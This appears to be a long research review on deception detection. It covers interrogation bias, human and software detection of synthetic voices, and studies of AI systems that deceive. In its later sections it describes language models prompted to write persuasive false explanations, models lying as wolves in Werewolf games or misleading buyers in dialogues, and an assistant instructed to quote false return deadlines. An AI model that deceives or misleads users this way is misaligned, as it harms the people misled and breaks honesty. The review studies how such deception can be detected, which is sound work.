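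Critics also argue that police do better with serious lies, as the officers who watched interviews of real suspects seemed to. Kassin and colleagues reply that those officers assessed individual statements rather than overall guilt, and that the study had no comparison group of ordinary people. These objections weaken the case that police have special skill, but they don't account for the officers' accuracy.

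### Questions that change the evidence

In all these experiments, the judges heard recordings, so their expectations could not affect what the speakers said. An interviewer's expectations, however, can change what a suspect says and does. Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003), in *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room*, tested this with 52 pairs of students. One student in each pair was a suspect, either guilty or innocent of a mock theft, and the other was an interrogator. The researchers led each interrogator to believe either that most suspects were guilty or that most were innocent. Each of the four combinations had 13 pairs.

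In *Behavioral confirmation in the interrogation room*, interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and pressed harder for a confession. They pressed especially hard when the suspect was innocent. One possible reason, from Kassin's 2005 review, is that innocent people's denials may provoke a more confrontational interrogation.

In a second phase, 78 other students listened to recordings of four interrogations, one from each combination. Some heard only the interrogator, some only the suspect and some both. They tended to judge suspects guilty when the interrogator had presumed guilt. The researchers explain this as behavioural confirmation, in which the interrogator's expectation changes the questions, the questions change the suspect's behaviour, and listeners attribute that behaviour to guilt rather than to the pressure. A listener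 with no prior opinion of the suspect can therefore come to share the interrogator's.

The experiment was small, and a student accused of a mock theft faces much less pressure than a real suspect. But it shows one way that any strong expectation could produce evidence that seems to confirm it. In their 2025 review, Kassin and colleagues suggest that racial stereotypes might work this way, with interrogators questioning Black suspects more harshly because they expect guilt. They also say that much more research is needed on how race affects interrogation.

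### Honest people who seem nervous

An honest person may be nervous simply because someone suspects them of lying. Anyone who mistakes this stress for deception is making what the psychologist Paul Ekman called the Othello error. The name comes from Shakespeare's character, who takes his wife's distress as proof that she has been unfaithful.

Interviewers can take both agitation and calm as signs of guilt, which makes it hard for an innocent person to avoid suspicion. Kassin describes the case of Tom Sawyer, a Florida man who became the main suspect in a murder because he flushed and seemed embarrassed in a first interview. Investigators didn't know that he had a social anxiety disorder that made him sweat and blush. They interrogated him for 16 hours and he confessed, but a judge suppressed the confession and the charges were later dropped. In another case, detectives suspected 14-year-old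 Michael Crowe of killing his sister because he showed too little emotion. He also confessed, before investigators found her blood on a stranger's clothes.

Case histories can't show how common the error is. In Hartwig and Bond's data, seeming nervous correlated 0.30 with being judged a liar but only 0.12 with lying. Nervousness is therefore a real cue, but people greatly overrate it. Some of its best-known signs, including fidgeting and blushing, have no consistent link with lying.

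The error may be less common when people only listen. In Bond and DePaulo's data, high stakes made speakers seem less honest only when judges could see them. Vocal pitch tends to rise under stress, but the evidence is mixed on whether people take a high voice as a sign of lying. In a 1981 review of 13 studies, judges associated a high voice with lying (r = 0.32). The correlation was only 0.07 in Hartwig and Bond's larger collection, and LieCatcher's raters trusted higher voices more.

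The psychologist Cynthia Najdowski has proposed that innocent Black suspects may become tense under questioning because they are aware of a stereotype that links them with crime, and may then behave in ways that interviewers associate with deception. Kassin and colleagues include this proposal in their 2025 review, but note that nobody has yet tested the full sequence in the context of confessions.

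### Confidence and accuracy

People who feel sure that they have caught a liar are not necessarily more likely to be right. In the first confession experiment, more confident participants were less accurate (r = −0.23), but this correlation combined students with investigators, who were more confident and less accurate than the students. By a rough calculation from the reported effects, the group difference alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18. The result is therefore better evidence that investigators were overconfident than that a judge's confidence is a reason to distrust their judgment.

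The second experiment gives further evidence of overconfidence. The investigators rated their confidence at 7.03 out of 10 but performed at chance level, and the students rated theirs at 5.74. Telling investigators the base rate had removed most of their bias but not their excess confidence. Experience doesn't always raise confidence, though. LieCatcher's raters who had done work related to lie detection were no more confident or accurate than the others.

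A listener's doubt may still be a weak sign that the speaker is lying, even when the listener judges the statement truthful. A 1997 meta-analysis, which Hartwig and Bond discuss, found that judges felt more confident after truthful statements than after deceptive ones, whichever verdict they gave.

### Separating the faults

Before trying to reduce false accusations, a researcher needs to know what causes them. If the judge's criterion has shifted toward accusing, correct and false accusations will both be more frequent, and information about the base rate may reduce both, but it won't improve d′. This is roughly what happened with the investigators, whose belief in true and false confessions fell together.

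Relying on a wrong cue lowers d′ itself. LieCatcher's raters, for example, might have done slightly better if they had stopped trusting high-pitched voices. But according to the lens equation, cues this weak limit how much a judge can gain by weighting them better. Hartwig and Bond therefore recommend interviews that make liars and honest people behave more differently, rather than training in which cues to look for.

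Neither adjustment to the judge will be enough when the interview has changed how the speaker behaves. An innocent suspect may stumble under pressure, and a listener with a neutral criterion may reasonably find that suspicious. In the scores, this will look like a lie bias or poor sensitivity in the listener, although the questioning caused the error. To detect the problem, a researcher has to vary the interviewer, for instance by having someone else question the same person neutrally and comparing the answers. A rater who tests a voice assistant by accusing it of lying would need the same check, because the accusation itself may make the assistant's answers more hesitant or inconsistent.

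## Can listeners tell that a voice is synthetic?

Researchers can score judgements of whether a voice is synthetic more easily than judgements of lying, because they know how each clip was made and don't have to infer anyone's intentions. In a typical test, listeners hear some clips of real people and some of synthetic speech, often called audio deepfakes, and label each clip "real" or "fake".

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, report the largest test so far, an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements. Players heard one clip at a time, could replay it as often as they liked, and judged whether it was real or synthetic. The game then showed them the right answer and a software detector's verdict. About half the clips were real. The others came from 138 speech systems, ranging from older research models to commercial services such as ElevenLabs.

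Müller had run the same game with other colleagues for *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021), in which 472 players judged fakes from 13 systems alongside real recordings. Accuracy on fakes barely changed between the two tests (72.9% to 71.2%), but accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more sceptical of all recordings, not worse at hearing the flaws that synthesis leaves in speech.

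### More sceptical, or less able to hear the difference?

Their figures support only part of this conclusion. If calling a fake clip "fake" counts as a hit and calling a real clip "fake" counts as a false alarm, sensitivity in the two years was:

2021: d′ = z(0.729) − z(0.273) = 0.61 + 0.60 = 1.21

2026: d′ = z(0.712) − z(0.359) = 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92

Players became slightly more inclined to call a clip fake, with the criterion moving from about 0 to −0.10, but they also lost about a quarter of their ability to tell fake speech from real.

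If players had kept their 2021 sensitivity and only grown more suspicious, raising as many false alarms as in 2026, they would have caught about 80% of fakes. If their sensitivity had fallen but they had not grown more suspicious, they would have been right about 68% of the time on both real and fake clips. The loss of sensitivity therefore accounts for about 5 of the 8.6 percentage points of accuracy lost on real recordings, and the added suspicion accounts for the rest. These estimates are rough because they pool everyone's answers and ignore differences between players.

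Detection of fakes, though steady on average, also varied widely between systems. Players caught 61.3% of clips from commercial services and 65.9% of those from systems that build speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds text. They caught 76.8% of clips from recent flow-matching models and 85.9% of those from ASVspoof 5, a standard research collection. If the false-alarm rate were the same for every system, d′ would be about 0.65 for the commercial voices and 1.44 for the ASVspoof collection.

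A much better controlled experiment helps explain why listeners call fewer real voices human when fakes improve. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played 40 recordings of real speakers to two groups of 50 British residents. One group heard them mixed with 40 generic AI voices, not modelled on any particular person, and called 81% of the real voices human. The other group heard the same recordings mixed with clones of the speakers, and called only 62% of the real voices human.

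The second group could hardly tell the two kinds of voice apart. They called 58% of the clones human, and their average d′ was 0.10, compared with 1.30 for the group that heard generic voices. Yet both groups leaned towards "human" by similar amounts. Listeners may set their standard for a human voice according to the range of voices they hear. If so, more realistic fakes would raise that standard, and listeners would mistake more real voices for synthetic ones. Lavan and colleagues similarly suggest that people second-guess themselves when the clones are convincing.

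The same thing could have happened in the online game, where the fakes of 2026 were generally more modern than those of 2021. If so, the players' doubts about real recordings would be a result of the fakes they heard in the same test, and wouldn't show that people have come to distrust the voices they hear in ordinary life.

The comparison has other limitations. The two games used different real recordings, so the later ones may have been harder to recognise as real. The players were volunteers who used their own equipment, and nobody knows how many took part in both years. They averaged about 32 rounds in 2021 and 20 in 2026, so the later players had less practice.

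The game also deliberately favored difficult fakes. Its software chose a system less often as players got better at catching it, so a system that players caught half the time would come up about five times as often as one they caught 90% of the time. Both games used this rule, but the later one had many more systems to choose from. Players would therefore probably have scored higher than 71.2% on an even mixture of the 138 systems, and the choice of clips could explain part of the apparent fall in d′.

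### Clones of particular people

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether voice clones pass as the particular people they imitate and, separately, whether they pass as human. They cloned 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, which was used to make a January 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden and urged Democrats not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Each clone required only two short recordings.

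In the identity test, 304 people heard two clips of different sentences and judged whether the same person had spoken both. Barrington and colleagues didn't tell them that any of the voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, people answered "same person" about 80% of the time. The typical listener gave that answer for only 11% of pairs in which two real people with similar voices were speaking, so people weren't just answering "same person" to everything.

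Another 300 people judged single clips and knew that some were AI-generated. They recognised 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Barrington and colleagues point out that even these rates may overstate how well people do outside the laboratory, because someone answering a phone call is usually thinking about what the caller wants rather than how the voice was produced.

Fakes from older systems were slightly easier to detect. In *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 people listened to real and synthetic clips in English or Mandarin. The synthetic clips were made with a speech model that was already dated at the time. Participants who judged one clip at a time identified 73.0% of the fakes but only 67.8% of the real recordings, so they mistook about a third of real speech for fake. Müller and Choong reported a similar result three years later. Detection was equally difficult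 in both languages.

In the table, the d′ values for Lavan and colleagues are averages across listeners, and the others are calculated from each study's overall rates.

| Test | Synthetic voices | Fakes recognised | Real voices recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* | 13 older systems | 72.9% | 72.7% | 1.21 |
| Mai and colleagues | One older system | 73.0% | 67.8% | 1.07 |
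| Barrington and colleagues | Commercial clones | 60.8% | 67.4% | 0.73 |
| Lavan and colleagues | Commercial generic voices | 59% | 81% | 1.30 |
| Lavan and colleagues | Commercial clones | 42% | 62% | 0.10 |
| Müller and Choong | 138 systems, old and new | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.92 |

People's accuracy depends heavily on which system made the voice, so no single figure describes human ability. The two tests of ElevenLabs clones also disagree. Lavan and colleagues made their clones from about four minutes of speech, which may have produced better copies. They also removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from every clip, real or synthetic, so listeners could not use these as clues. When they played all three kinds of voice to a new group, people called 72% of the real voices human, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices.

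Voice clones did not sound more human than real voices, although other researchers have found that AI-generated faces can seem more human than real ones. Listeners rated a few individual clones as more real than the people they imitated, but each comparison used only one sentence.

### Scam calls and spliced recordings

Most of these tests use short, neutral sentences. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the opening seconds of fraudulent phone calls about a bank account, a tax problem, a lottery and a television prize. Two men and two commercial AI voices each read two of the four scripts, once calmly and once urgently, so every script had human and synthetic versions. The 22 American listeners judged all 16 clips.

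On average, listeners distinguished AI clips from human ones at about chance level (mean d′ was about zero). Their most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. The human recording that misled the most people was an urgent warning about a bank account, which 68% of listeners thought was artificial.

Bhatti and colleagues also report an accuracy of 37.5% and describe it as worse than guessing. But they counted "uncertain" answers as mistakes, so the figure isn't comparable with the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The experiment also had only 22 listeners and two human speakers, and one of the men may just have sounded wooden when reading from a script. It is better evidence that people can confuse the two kinds of voice than of how often they do.

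A fraudster could also insert a few synthetic words into a real recording. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark any part of a clip that sounded artificial. Five clips were real, five were fully synthetic and ten mixed the two, and all had some background noise. People marked 29.3% of the synthetic speech in the mixed clips but only 8.3% of it in the fully synthetic ones. They left 96.4% of the real clips unmarked.

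These low figures partly reflect the task. Leaving a clip unmarked in effect meant answering "real", and flagging one odd moment in a fully synthetic clip earned credit for less than half a second of it. Comparing the fully synthetic clips with the real ones gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a criterion of about 1.6, which indicates a very strong tendency to leave speech unmarked. Because people could mark as much or as little as they liked, the task has no fixed chance level, although Erscoi and Kinnunen call the performance on fully synthetic speech "below chance".

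Listeners still seem to have noticed differences that they didn't mark. They rated the fully synthetic voices as more mechanical and less expressive than the real ones, with the mixed clips in between. Perhaps they noticed that a voice was slightly odd but didn't think that was enough to call it fake. They may also have needed something to compare it with, which a mixed clip provides.

Mai and colleagues played some people a real and a fake version of the same sentence and asked which was fake. These listeners chose correctly 85.6% of the time. Part of this improvement comes from the format, since a listener with a d′ of 1.07 would get about 78% right when choosing between two clips. The rest suggests that a reference recording helps, but someone who gets a suspicious call rarely has a recording of the real person saying the same thing.

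Erscoi and Kinnunen also told some participants that the audio came from an exciting new technology and others that a malicious group was targeting the platform, and they labelled half the clips as coming from "a verified source". Neither the descriptions nor the labels had a reliable overall effect on how well people detected synthetic speech. But all the participants knew that their task was to find fakes, so they probably paid less attention to such hints than they would elsewhere.

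### What people listen for

Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study most often said they had recognised AI voices by their inflection, breathing and background noise. Participants in Mai and colleagues' study mentioned pauses, intonation, pronunciation and speed, but they gave much the same reasons when they were wrong as when they were right.

People who heard the scam calls tended to treat flaws as signs of a human speaker. They trusted voices that said "um", paused, stumbled or audibly took a breath, and suspected voices that were flat or "too flawless". But Bhatti and colleagues had written the same hesitations into the scripts for the men and the AI voices, so listeners could not use an "um" to tell them apart. A few listeners relied instead on what they knew about callers. One decided that a voice was artificial because banks use automated systems. That might be a sensible guess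 about a real call, but it did not help in this test because every script had both a human and an AI version.

Some imperfections help listeners judge some recordings. In Barrington and colleagues' main test, every listener correctly identified the same six clips. All six were real, five were unscripted, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations. Across all the clips, however, the amount of background noise made no significant difference to accuracy. The least accurate fifth of listeners relied on breathing as much as inflection, while the most accurate fifth paid more attention to the pace of speech.

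Accent can mislead people too. The British listeners in Lavan and colleagues' experiments were more likely to call a voice human if it had a British accent than an American one. They may have been responding to familiarity, which has nothing to do with how the voice was made. An inconsistent accent is a better clue. Sun and colleagues explain that speech software may pronounce common words reliably but rare ones with irregular accents.

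Cues to synthetic speech go out of date because they depend on what current systems do badly. Early systems joined recorded fragments of speech, often with audible breaks between them, and their rhythm sounded mechanical. Newer systems can reproduce hesitation and changes of tone, and a fraudster can type "um" into the script, so anyone who learned to listen for a robotic voice would now miss most clones. Noise-removal software can also make a real recording sound suspiciously clean, and a call-centre worker reading from a card may sound flat. A listener who keeps using the old cues will therefore mistake some synthetic voices for real ones and some real voices for synthetic ones.

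Longer and less scripted speech may be harder to fake. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged such clips more accurately, and they suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep the conversation going. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 76.7% for unscripted clips and 56.7% for scripted ones, although the researchers couldn't fully separate the effects of length and spontaneity. The cloned voices in the unscripted clips were reading transcripts of spontaneous human speech. A voice assistant that composes its own answers might sound more natural, or might be easier to detect because of what it says, so the advice still needs testing in live conversations.

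### Practice and examples

Players of the online game did improve, from 67.0% accuracy in their first five rounds to 71.0% among those who had played more than 15, but accuracy levelled off after about 20 rounds. Some of this gain may come from weaker players dropping out, since only 136 people were left by round 50. The game also told players the correct answer after each guess, which hardly anyone gets in everyday life.

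Mai and colleagues gave no such feedback, and their participants did no better at the end of 20 clips than at the beginning. Playing a clip more often didn't help either. Half the participants had first listened to five labelled deepfakes, which raised their score by about 3.8 points on a measure of accuracy that also accounted for confidence. The improvement was small, and the examples came from the same system and speaker as the test clips.

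Teaching people specific cues may help in doubtful cases. Sun and colleagues describe a short course for undergraduates that covered features such as pitch, pauses and audible breath. Afterwards, the students gave fewer "unsure" answers and correctly classified more of the clips that had first puzzled them. General training in computer security seems less useful. In Bhatti and colleagues' test, people with such training misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips, compared with 10 for the whole group.

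In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, researchers recorded electrical activity in listeners' brains as they sorted human and AI speech before and after brief training. The training changed the listeners' neural responses but left them no better at telling human and AI speech apart. Like Erscoi and Kinnunen's quality ratings, this suggests that people may register differences they fail to use, though a change in brain activity doesn't prove that they were aware of any difference.

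Several listeners together can do much better than one. When Mai and colleagues averaged everyone's confidence-weighted answers to each clip, a randomly chosen fake seemed more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip about 95% of the time, compared with about 75% for individual judgements. This could help an organisation that checks recordings for authenticity, but not a person who has to decide during a phone call. Averaging also depends on listeners making different mistakes, so it won't catch a clone that fools nearly everyone.

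### How accurate are software detectors?

In Müller and Choong's game, the detector was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the players overall. It was over 99% accurate on four of the ten families of speech system. It was least accurate on systems that build speech piece by piece (83.7%) and on diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually refine it into speech (84.7%).

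These results may not carry over to voices from new systems. Müller and Choong acknowledge that detectors often perform poorly on speech from systems that were not in their training data. The researchers trained the detector themselves on a mix of public and private data, and the clips in the game came from public collections and available systems, so the training data may have included similar voices. Müller also works for Resemble AI, and the paper includes that company's synthetic voices among its commercial examples.

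Mai and colleagues found that detectors separated real clips from fakes perfectly when they were trained on the same speakers and speech model used in the test. But detectors trained on other data often called real recordings fake. They ranked a fake as more suspicious than a real clip only about 25% of the time, which is much worse than guessing and worse than a person with no experience of those speakers or that model would have done.

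People and software also fail on different clips. Sun and colleagues describe a 2024 comparison by Kevin Warren's team in which people recognised real speech more often than several detectors did and caught some obviously robotic clips that the software missed. A detector's or listener's accuracy therefore means little unless we know which voices and recording conditions were used in the test.

### Why the source doesn't settle the truth

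Eight of the 16 scam calls used synthetic voices, and the other eight used human ones. A listener who could identify synthetic voices perfectly would reject the first eight but might still fall for the rest. In the bank script, the caller asks for the three-digit security number on the listener's card, and this request is just as dangerous from a human as from a machine.

Recognising a synthetic voice is more useful for detecting a lie when the voice is part of the lie. In 2020, fraudsters cloned the voice of a company director and persuaded a bank manager in Hong Kong to transfer $400,000. If he had realised that the voice was synthetic, he would have had good reason to doubt who was calling. That would have corrected a false belief about the caller's identity, but a cloned voice does not by itself show that a caller is dishonest. Some people who have lost the ability to speak use a clone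 of their own voice.

With most voice assistants, listeners already know that the voice is synthetic, but they can't tell from this whether what it says is true. For example, if a shop's assistant announces that it is an AI system and then says a coat can be returned, the customer still has to check the returns policy.

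## Can people tell when an AI system's statements are deceptive?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from written text. The results should carry over to the words a synthetic voice reads out, though the voice may change how people receive them. Most of the experiments measure whether people believe false statements, or what they notice in the wording, rather than whether they recognise that a system is deceiving them.

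### False explanations of news headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, showed 589 Americans 20 news headlines each, some true and some false. Participants rated each headline from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their rating. Half of the feedback was wrong. About half the participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while the others also saw an explanation.

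The researchers generated the explanations by having GPT-3, an early language model, complete the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." regardless of the facts. According to one false headline, Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour that would stop in Raleigh. This counts as deception because the researchers had GPT-3 justify a false claim.

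The researchers estimated that a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The explanations mostly made the wrong verdict more convincing, even though they gave readers more material to check for errors.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional, as false news tends to be. A simpler possibility is that most first ratings were roughly right, which left deceptive explanations more room to change them. For example, someone who gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. The researchers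 had not preregistered this comparison, so it needs a planned test.

Few personal qualities protected people. Participants who scored high on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether someone resists an obvious but wrong first answer, were not significantly harder to mislead. Those who trusted AI less were less affected by wrong labels, but their lower trust did not reduce the extra influence of the explanations. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports that participants who claimed more knowledge of a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Overconfidence might explain this, but participants rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so a persuasive explanation may have made them feel well informed.

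Participants believed false headlines less when the AI's deceptive explanation was logically invalid (β = −0.35, p = 0.02), but invalid explanations made no significant difference for true headlines. An explanation is valid if the AI's claim that the headline is true or false must be correct whenever the explanation is true. Suppose the AI says that an invented headline about a city closing its main library is true. "The council voted on Monday to close it" would be a valid explanation even if no such vote took place. An accurate statement such as "The library has fewer visitors than it used to" could still be invalid, because it doesn't establish that the library is closing.

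MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) cites this as a reason to teach people logical thinking. But the experiment varied the quality of the explanations, not the readers' training. Logic also doesn't help readers detect the invented council vote, where the reasoning is sound but the stated fact is false.

The labels in such experiments can also be wrong. Danry and colleagues ran a parallel test with trivia in 2024. In one example, they labelled the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labelled an explanation that correctly says the box is bright orange as deceptive. Anyone who believed that explanation would have counted as misled, though the trivia results are separate from those for headlines.

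### Who checks a chatbot's answer?

A search engine could expose many false explanations if people used it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a web search button underneath. Participants could also open any other site or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded where they went. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot told some participants it was bottlenose dolphins, which is correct, and others Asian elephants. Each participant was meant to see three right answers and three wrong ones.

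The wrong answers came from GPT-4.1, a language model that sometimes got these questions wrong by itself. They were errors, not deception. But a person who accepts an honest mistake would probably accept the same sentence from a system with a motive to mislead, so the results suggest how easily people could believe a deceptive answer.

Whether participants checked an answer was mostly a matter of habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. An error in the answer had no detectable effect on whether people checked it, which suggests that the wrong answers looked no more suspicious than the right ones.

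When participants thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they were more likely to search elsewhere and rejected more of its wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones. They seem to have become more willing to reject answers in general, rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants who trusted the chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Familiarity with AI terms was more promising because it was associated with better accuracy on wrong answers and no significant loss on right ones, though the overall benefit fell just short of significance (p = 0.064).

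Opening more websites did not predict better answers. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so a quick search could easily confirm the chatbot's mistake. People who used other AI tools more than most got more answers right, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than they usually did. Their advantage may therefore reflect the kind of people who use several tools.

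Yazan and colleagues also varied how friendly the chatbot was. The warm version gave the same answers as the neutral one, but added emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the topic further. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one. Warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy, perhaps because each question had two other wrong options and people who rejected the chatbot's answer often chose one of those.

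The researchers stress that warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong. But the estimated effect was almost as large when it was right (p = 0.057), so warmth may make people agree more with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Some effect is also plausible because *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites work in which warm and competent chatbots were better at persuading people to donate to charity.

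Only seven participants mentioned warmth when they explained how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them saw it as a drawback. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth influences people without their noticing, though participants may have noticed it and not thought it important. The sample may also be unusual, since most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install a browser extension.

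### What people regard as deceptive

People may also disagree with researchers about what deception is. Abdulhai and colleagues compared several measures of deception with human judgments. They had pairs of language models hold conversations in four settings: a seller inviting a buyer to see a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and two parties bargaining over items. Twenty people then rated 60 dialogues, 15 from each setting, on a scale from 1 to 5 for how deceptive they were.

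The researchers calculated five scores for the dialogues. A language model given the facts judged the speaker's lines for the first three, and another model estimated the listener's beliefs for the other two.

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception rating | How deceptive each line is, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
| Falsehood count | Share of lines containing false information | 0.609 |
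| Deception count | Share of lines judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs change | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener ends up | 0.788 |

Belief misalignment has a simple formula:

belief misalignment = (final distance from the truth − initial distance from the truth) / number of messages from the speaker

Suppose a house is small and has no garage. The buyer initially thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it is spacious and the same chance that it has a garage. Since both are false, the distance from the truth is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. After two messages from the seller, the buyer puts the chances at 0.9 and 0.7, which makes the distance 1.6. Belief misalignment is therefore (1.6 − 1.0)/2 = 0.3.

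An honest seller might instead have lowered the two chances to 0.1 and 0.3. The buyer's beliefs would have changed by the same amount, so deceptive regret would be 0.3 for both sellers. Belief misalignment would be −0.3 for the honest seller, because the buyer would have ended up closer to the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues think belief misalignment matched human ratings best because it makes this distinction. It can also capture impressions that build up over several messages or come from what the speaker leaves out, which a judge would miss by considering each line separately.

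The results for the four settings fit this explanation. The charity dialogues had the lowest share of lines with false information but the highest belief misalignment, while the bargaining dialogues had the highest share and the lowest misalignment. A speaker can apparently mislead a listener without saying much that is false, although a model estimated the listener's beliefs and may have made errors.

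With only 60 dialogues, the ranking is uncertain. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the top correlation runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so its lead over deceptive regret could be due to chance. The study also can't provide a hit rate or d′ for human raters, because it had no independent label for which dialogues were deceptive. The correlations suggest that people call a conversation deceptive when it leaves the listener misinformed. If so, raters may also call honest mistakes deceptive.

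### What raters noticed in a game of hidden roles

Listeners who can't easily check the facts may look for signs of deception in how a system expresses itself. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, searched for such signs in 150 games of Werewolf, which 12 language models played in Chinese. Each game has 12 players. The wolves know one another and secretly choose a victim each night. During the day all surviving players speak and vote on whom to eliminate, so a wolf has to pretend to be one of the others.

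Three people who knew the game scored 392 of these speeches from 0 to 3 on six traits, without knowing which role or model each speech came from. The researchers then compared ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, adjusting for the model and the length of the speech. Wolves scored 0.42 points higher for over-explaining, 0.32 for presenting themselves as reliable or fair, 0.26 for talking about themselves and 0.19 for emotional emphasis. Wolves and villagers did not differ reliably in how often they made confident claims with little basis or appealed to loyalty instead of giving evidence.

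The raters agreed closely with one another, which shows only that they used the scale in the same way. Cui and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as labels of truthfulness, because nobody checked whether any statement was true. A player's role can't replace that check, since wolves can state facts and villagers can be mistaken. Wolves also know more than villagers and want a different outcome, which could change how they talk even when they are telling the truth. A text classifier distinguished villagers from the special roles on their own side, such as the witch and the hunter, with 89.8% accuracy, although neither group has a wolf's reasons to deceive. Much of the difference in how players talk may therefore come from their different roles in the game.

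The raters scored traits rather than guessing who was a wolf, so the study doesn't show whether people could have caught the wolves. The researchers also kept the four traits that showed a difference partly because AI raters had already found a difference in them. The study included no games between people, so it can't show whether over-explaining is typical of language models or of anyone who plays a wolf.

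Counting words was even less dependable. Of the 12 kinds of wording that the researchers counted, emotional intensifiers separated wolves from villagers best, but almost all of the difference came from the word *tai* ("too"). Removing it from the list reduced the difference from 0.139 to 0.002. One wolf used the word to argue about evidence rather than to express emotion, saying that two matching reports were "too much of a coincidence". Wolves also used more words of both certainty and uncertainty than villagers did, so neither was a sign of honesty.

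### Which cues to human lying could expose a machine?

Cues to human lying arise from the difficulties of lying. Liars may fear being caught, may have to work harder than honest speakers, and have to remember what they have already said. An AI system may have none of these difficulties. There are few experimental results on how this affects each cue, so most conclusions rest on reasoning about how the systems work.

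People hesitate when they have to invent an answer as they speak, and the liars in the Columbia interviews said "um" more often than honest speakers. A synthetic voice reading finished text doesn't have to search for words, and an "um" may be part of the script. A speech model that generates audio directly is harder to judge, because it learns from recordings of people and might learn to hesitate where they do, perhaps even where they tend to hesitate when lying. Those hesitations would be imitation, though, and a developer could train the model to stop producing them.

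Nervousness is even less likely to reveal deception in a voice assistant, which has no racing heart or dry mouth to affect its voice. If it sounds shaky, the cause is probably its settings or the recordings it learned from. A speech model might sound anxious when a caller accuses it of lying because people in its training data sounded anxious when accused, whether or not they were honest. A caller who took this as a sign of guilt would be making the Othello error. A calm voice is equally weak evidence of honesty, since a developer can make every answer sound calm.

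A caller cannot tell from a single pause whether an AI system is being deceptive. A model that plans a deception in written reasoning before it speaks could take longer than one that simply gives the answer. But it could also take longer to answer a difficult question honestly, and a web search or a poor connection would delay it too. A tester might be able to separate these causes by asking the same question many times under controlled conditions. Even among people, delays did not reliably indicate lies in the Columbia recordings.

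Human liars tend to give fewer details, since each one takes effort to invent and might expose them later. A language model can write an invented detail as easily as a real one. GPT-3 supplied the bus tour and its stop in Raleigh without having to remember either. Danry and colleagues found no statistical difference between their honest and deceptive explanations in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. They had selected the explanations for quality, so deceptive text can resemble honest text in these ways but may not always do so. The wolves' over-explaining also suggests that a lack of detail is the wrong sign to look for. Details can still help a listener who looks them up, because every name or date is another claim that could be false.

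The remaining cues depend less on what the speaker feels. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* lists hidden goals, inconsistencies and warnings from other people among the triggers that can override the truth default, and any of these could apply to a machine.

Contradictions can help people spot deception by a voice assistant, but less reliably than with a human liar. A person may forget an earlier story, whereas an assistant usually has the whole conversation available as text and can stay consistent with it. It is more likely to contradict itself in a very long conversation, or across separate calls in which it cannot see what it told other people. Two customers might find that the same assistant gave them different deadlines for returning the same coat. But if the shop has instructed it to quote a false deadline of 14 days, their answers will match.

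Contradictions also have innocent causes. Yazan and colleagues repeatedly asked the same chatbot the same questions and got both right and wrong answers. An inconsistency therefore shows that at least one answer is unreliable, but not that the system is deceiving anyone. It is better evidence of deception when the false answers serve the system's interests, for example if only customers who ask for expensive refunds are told the shorter deadline.

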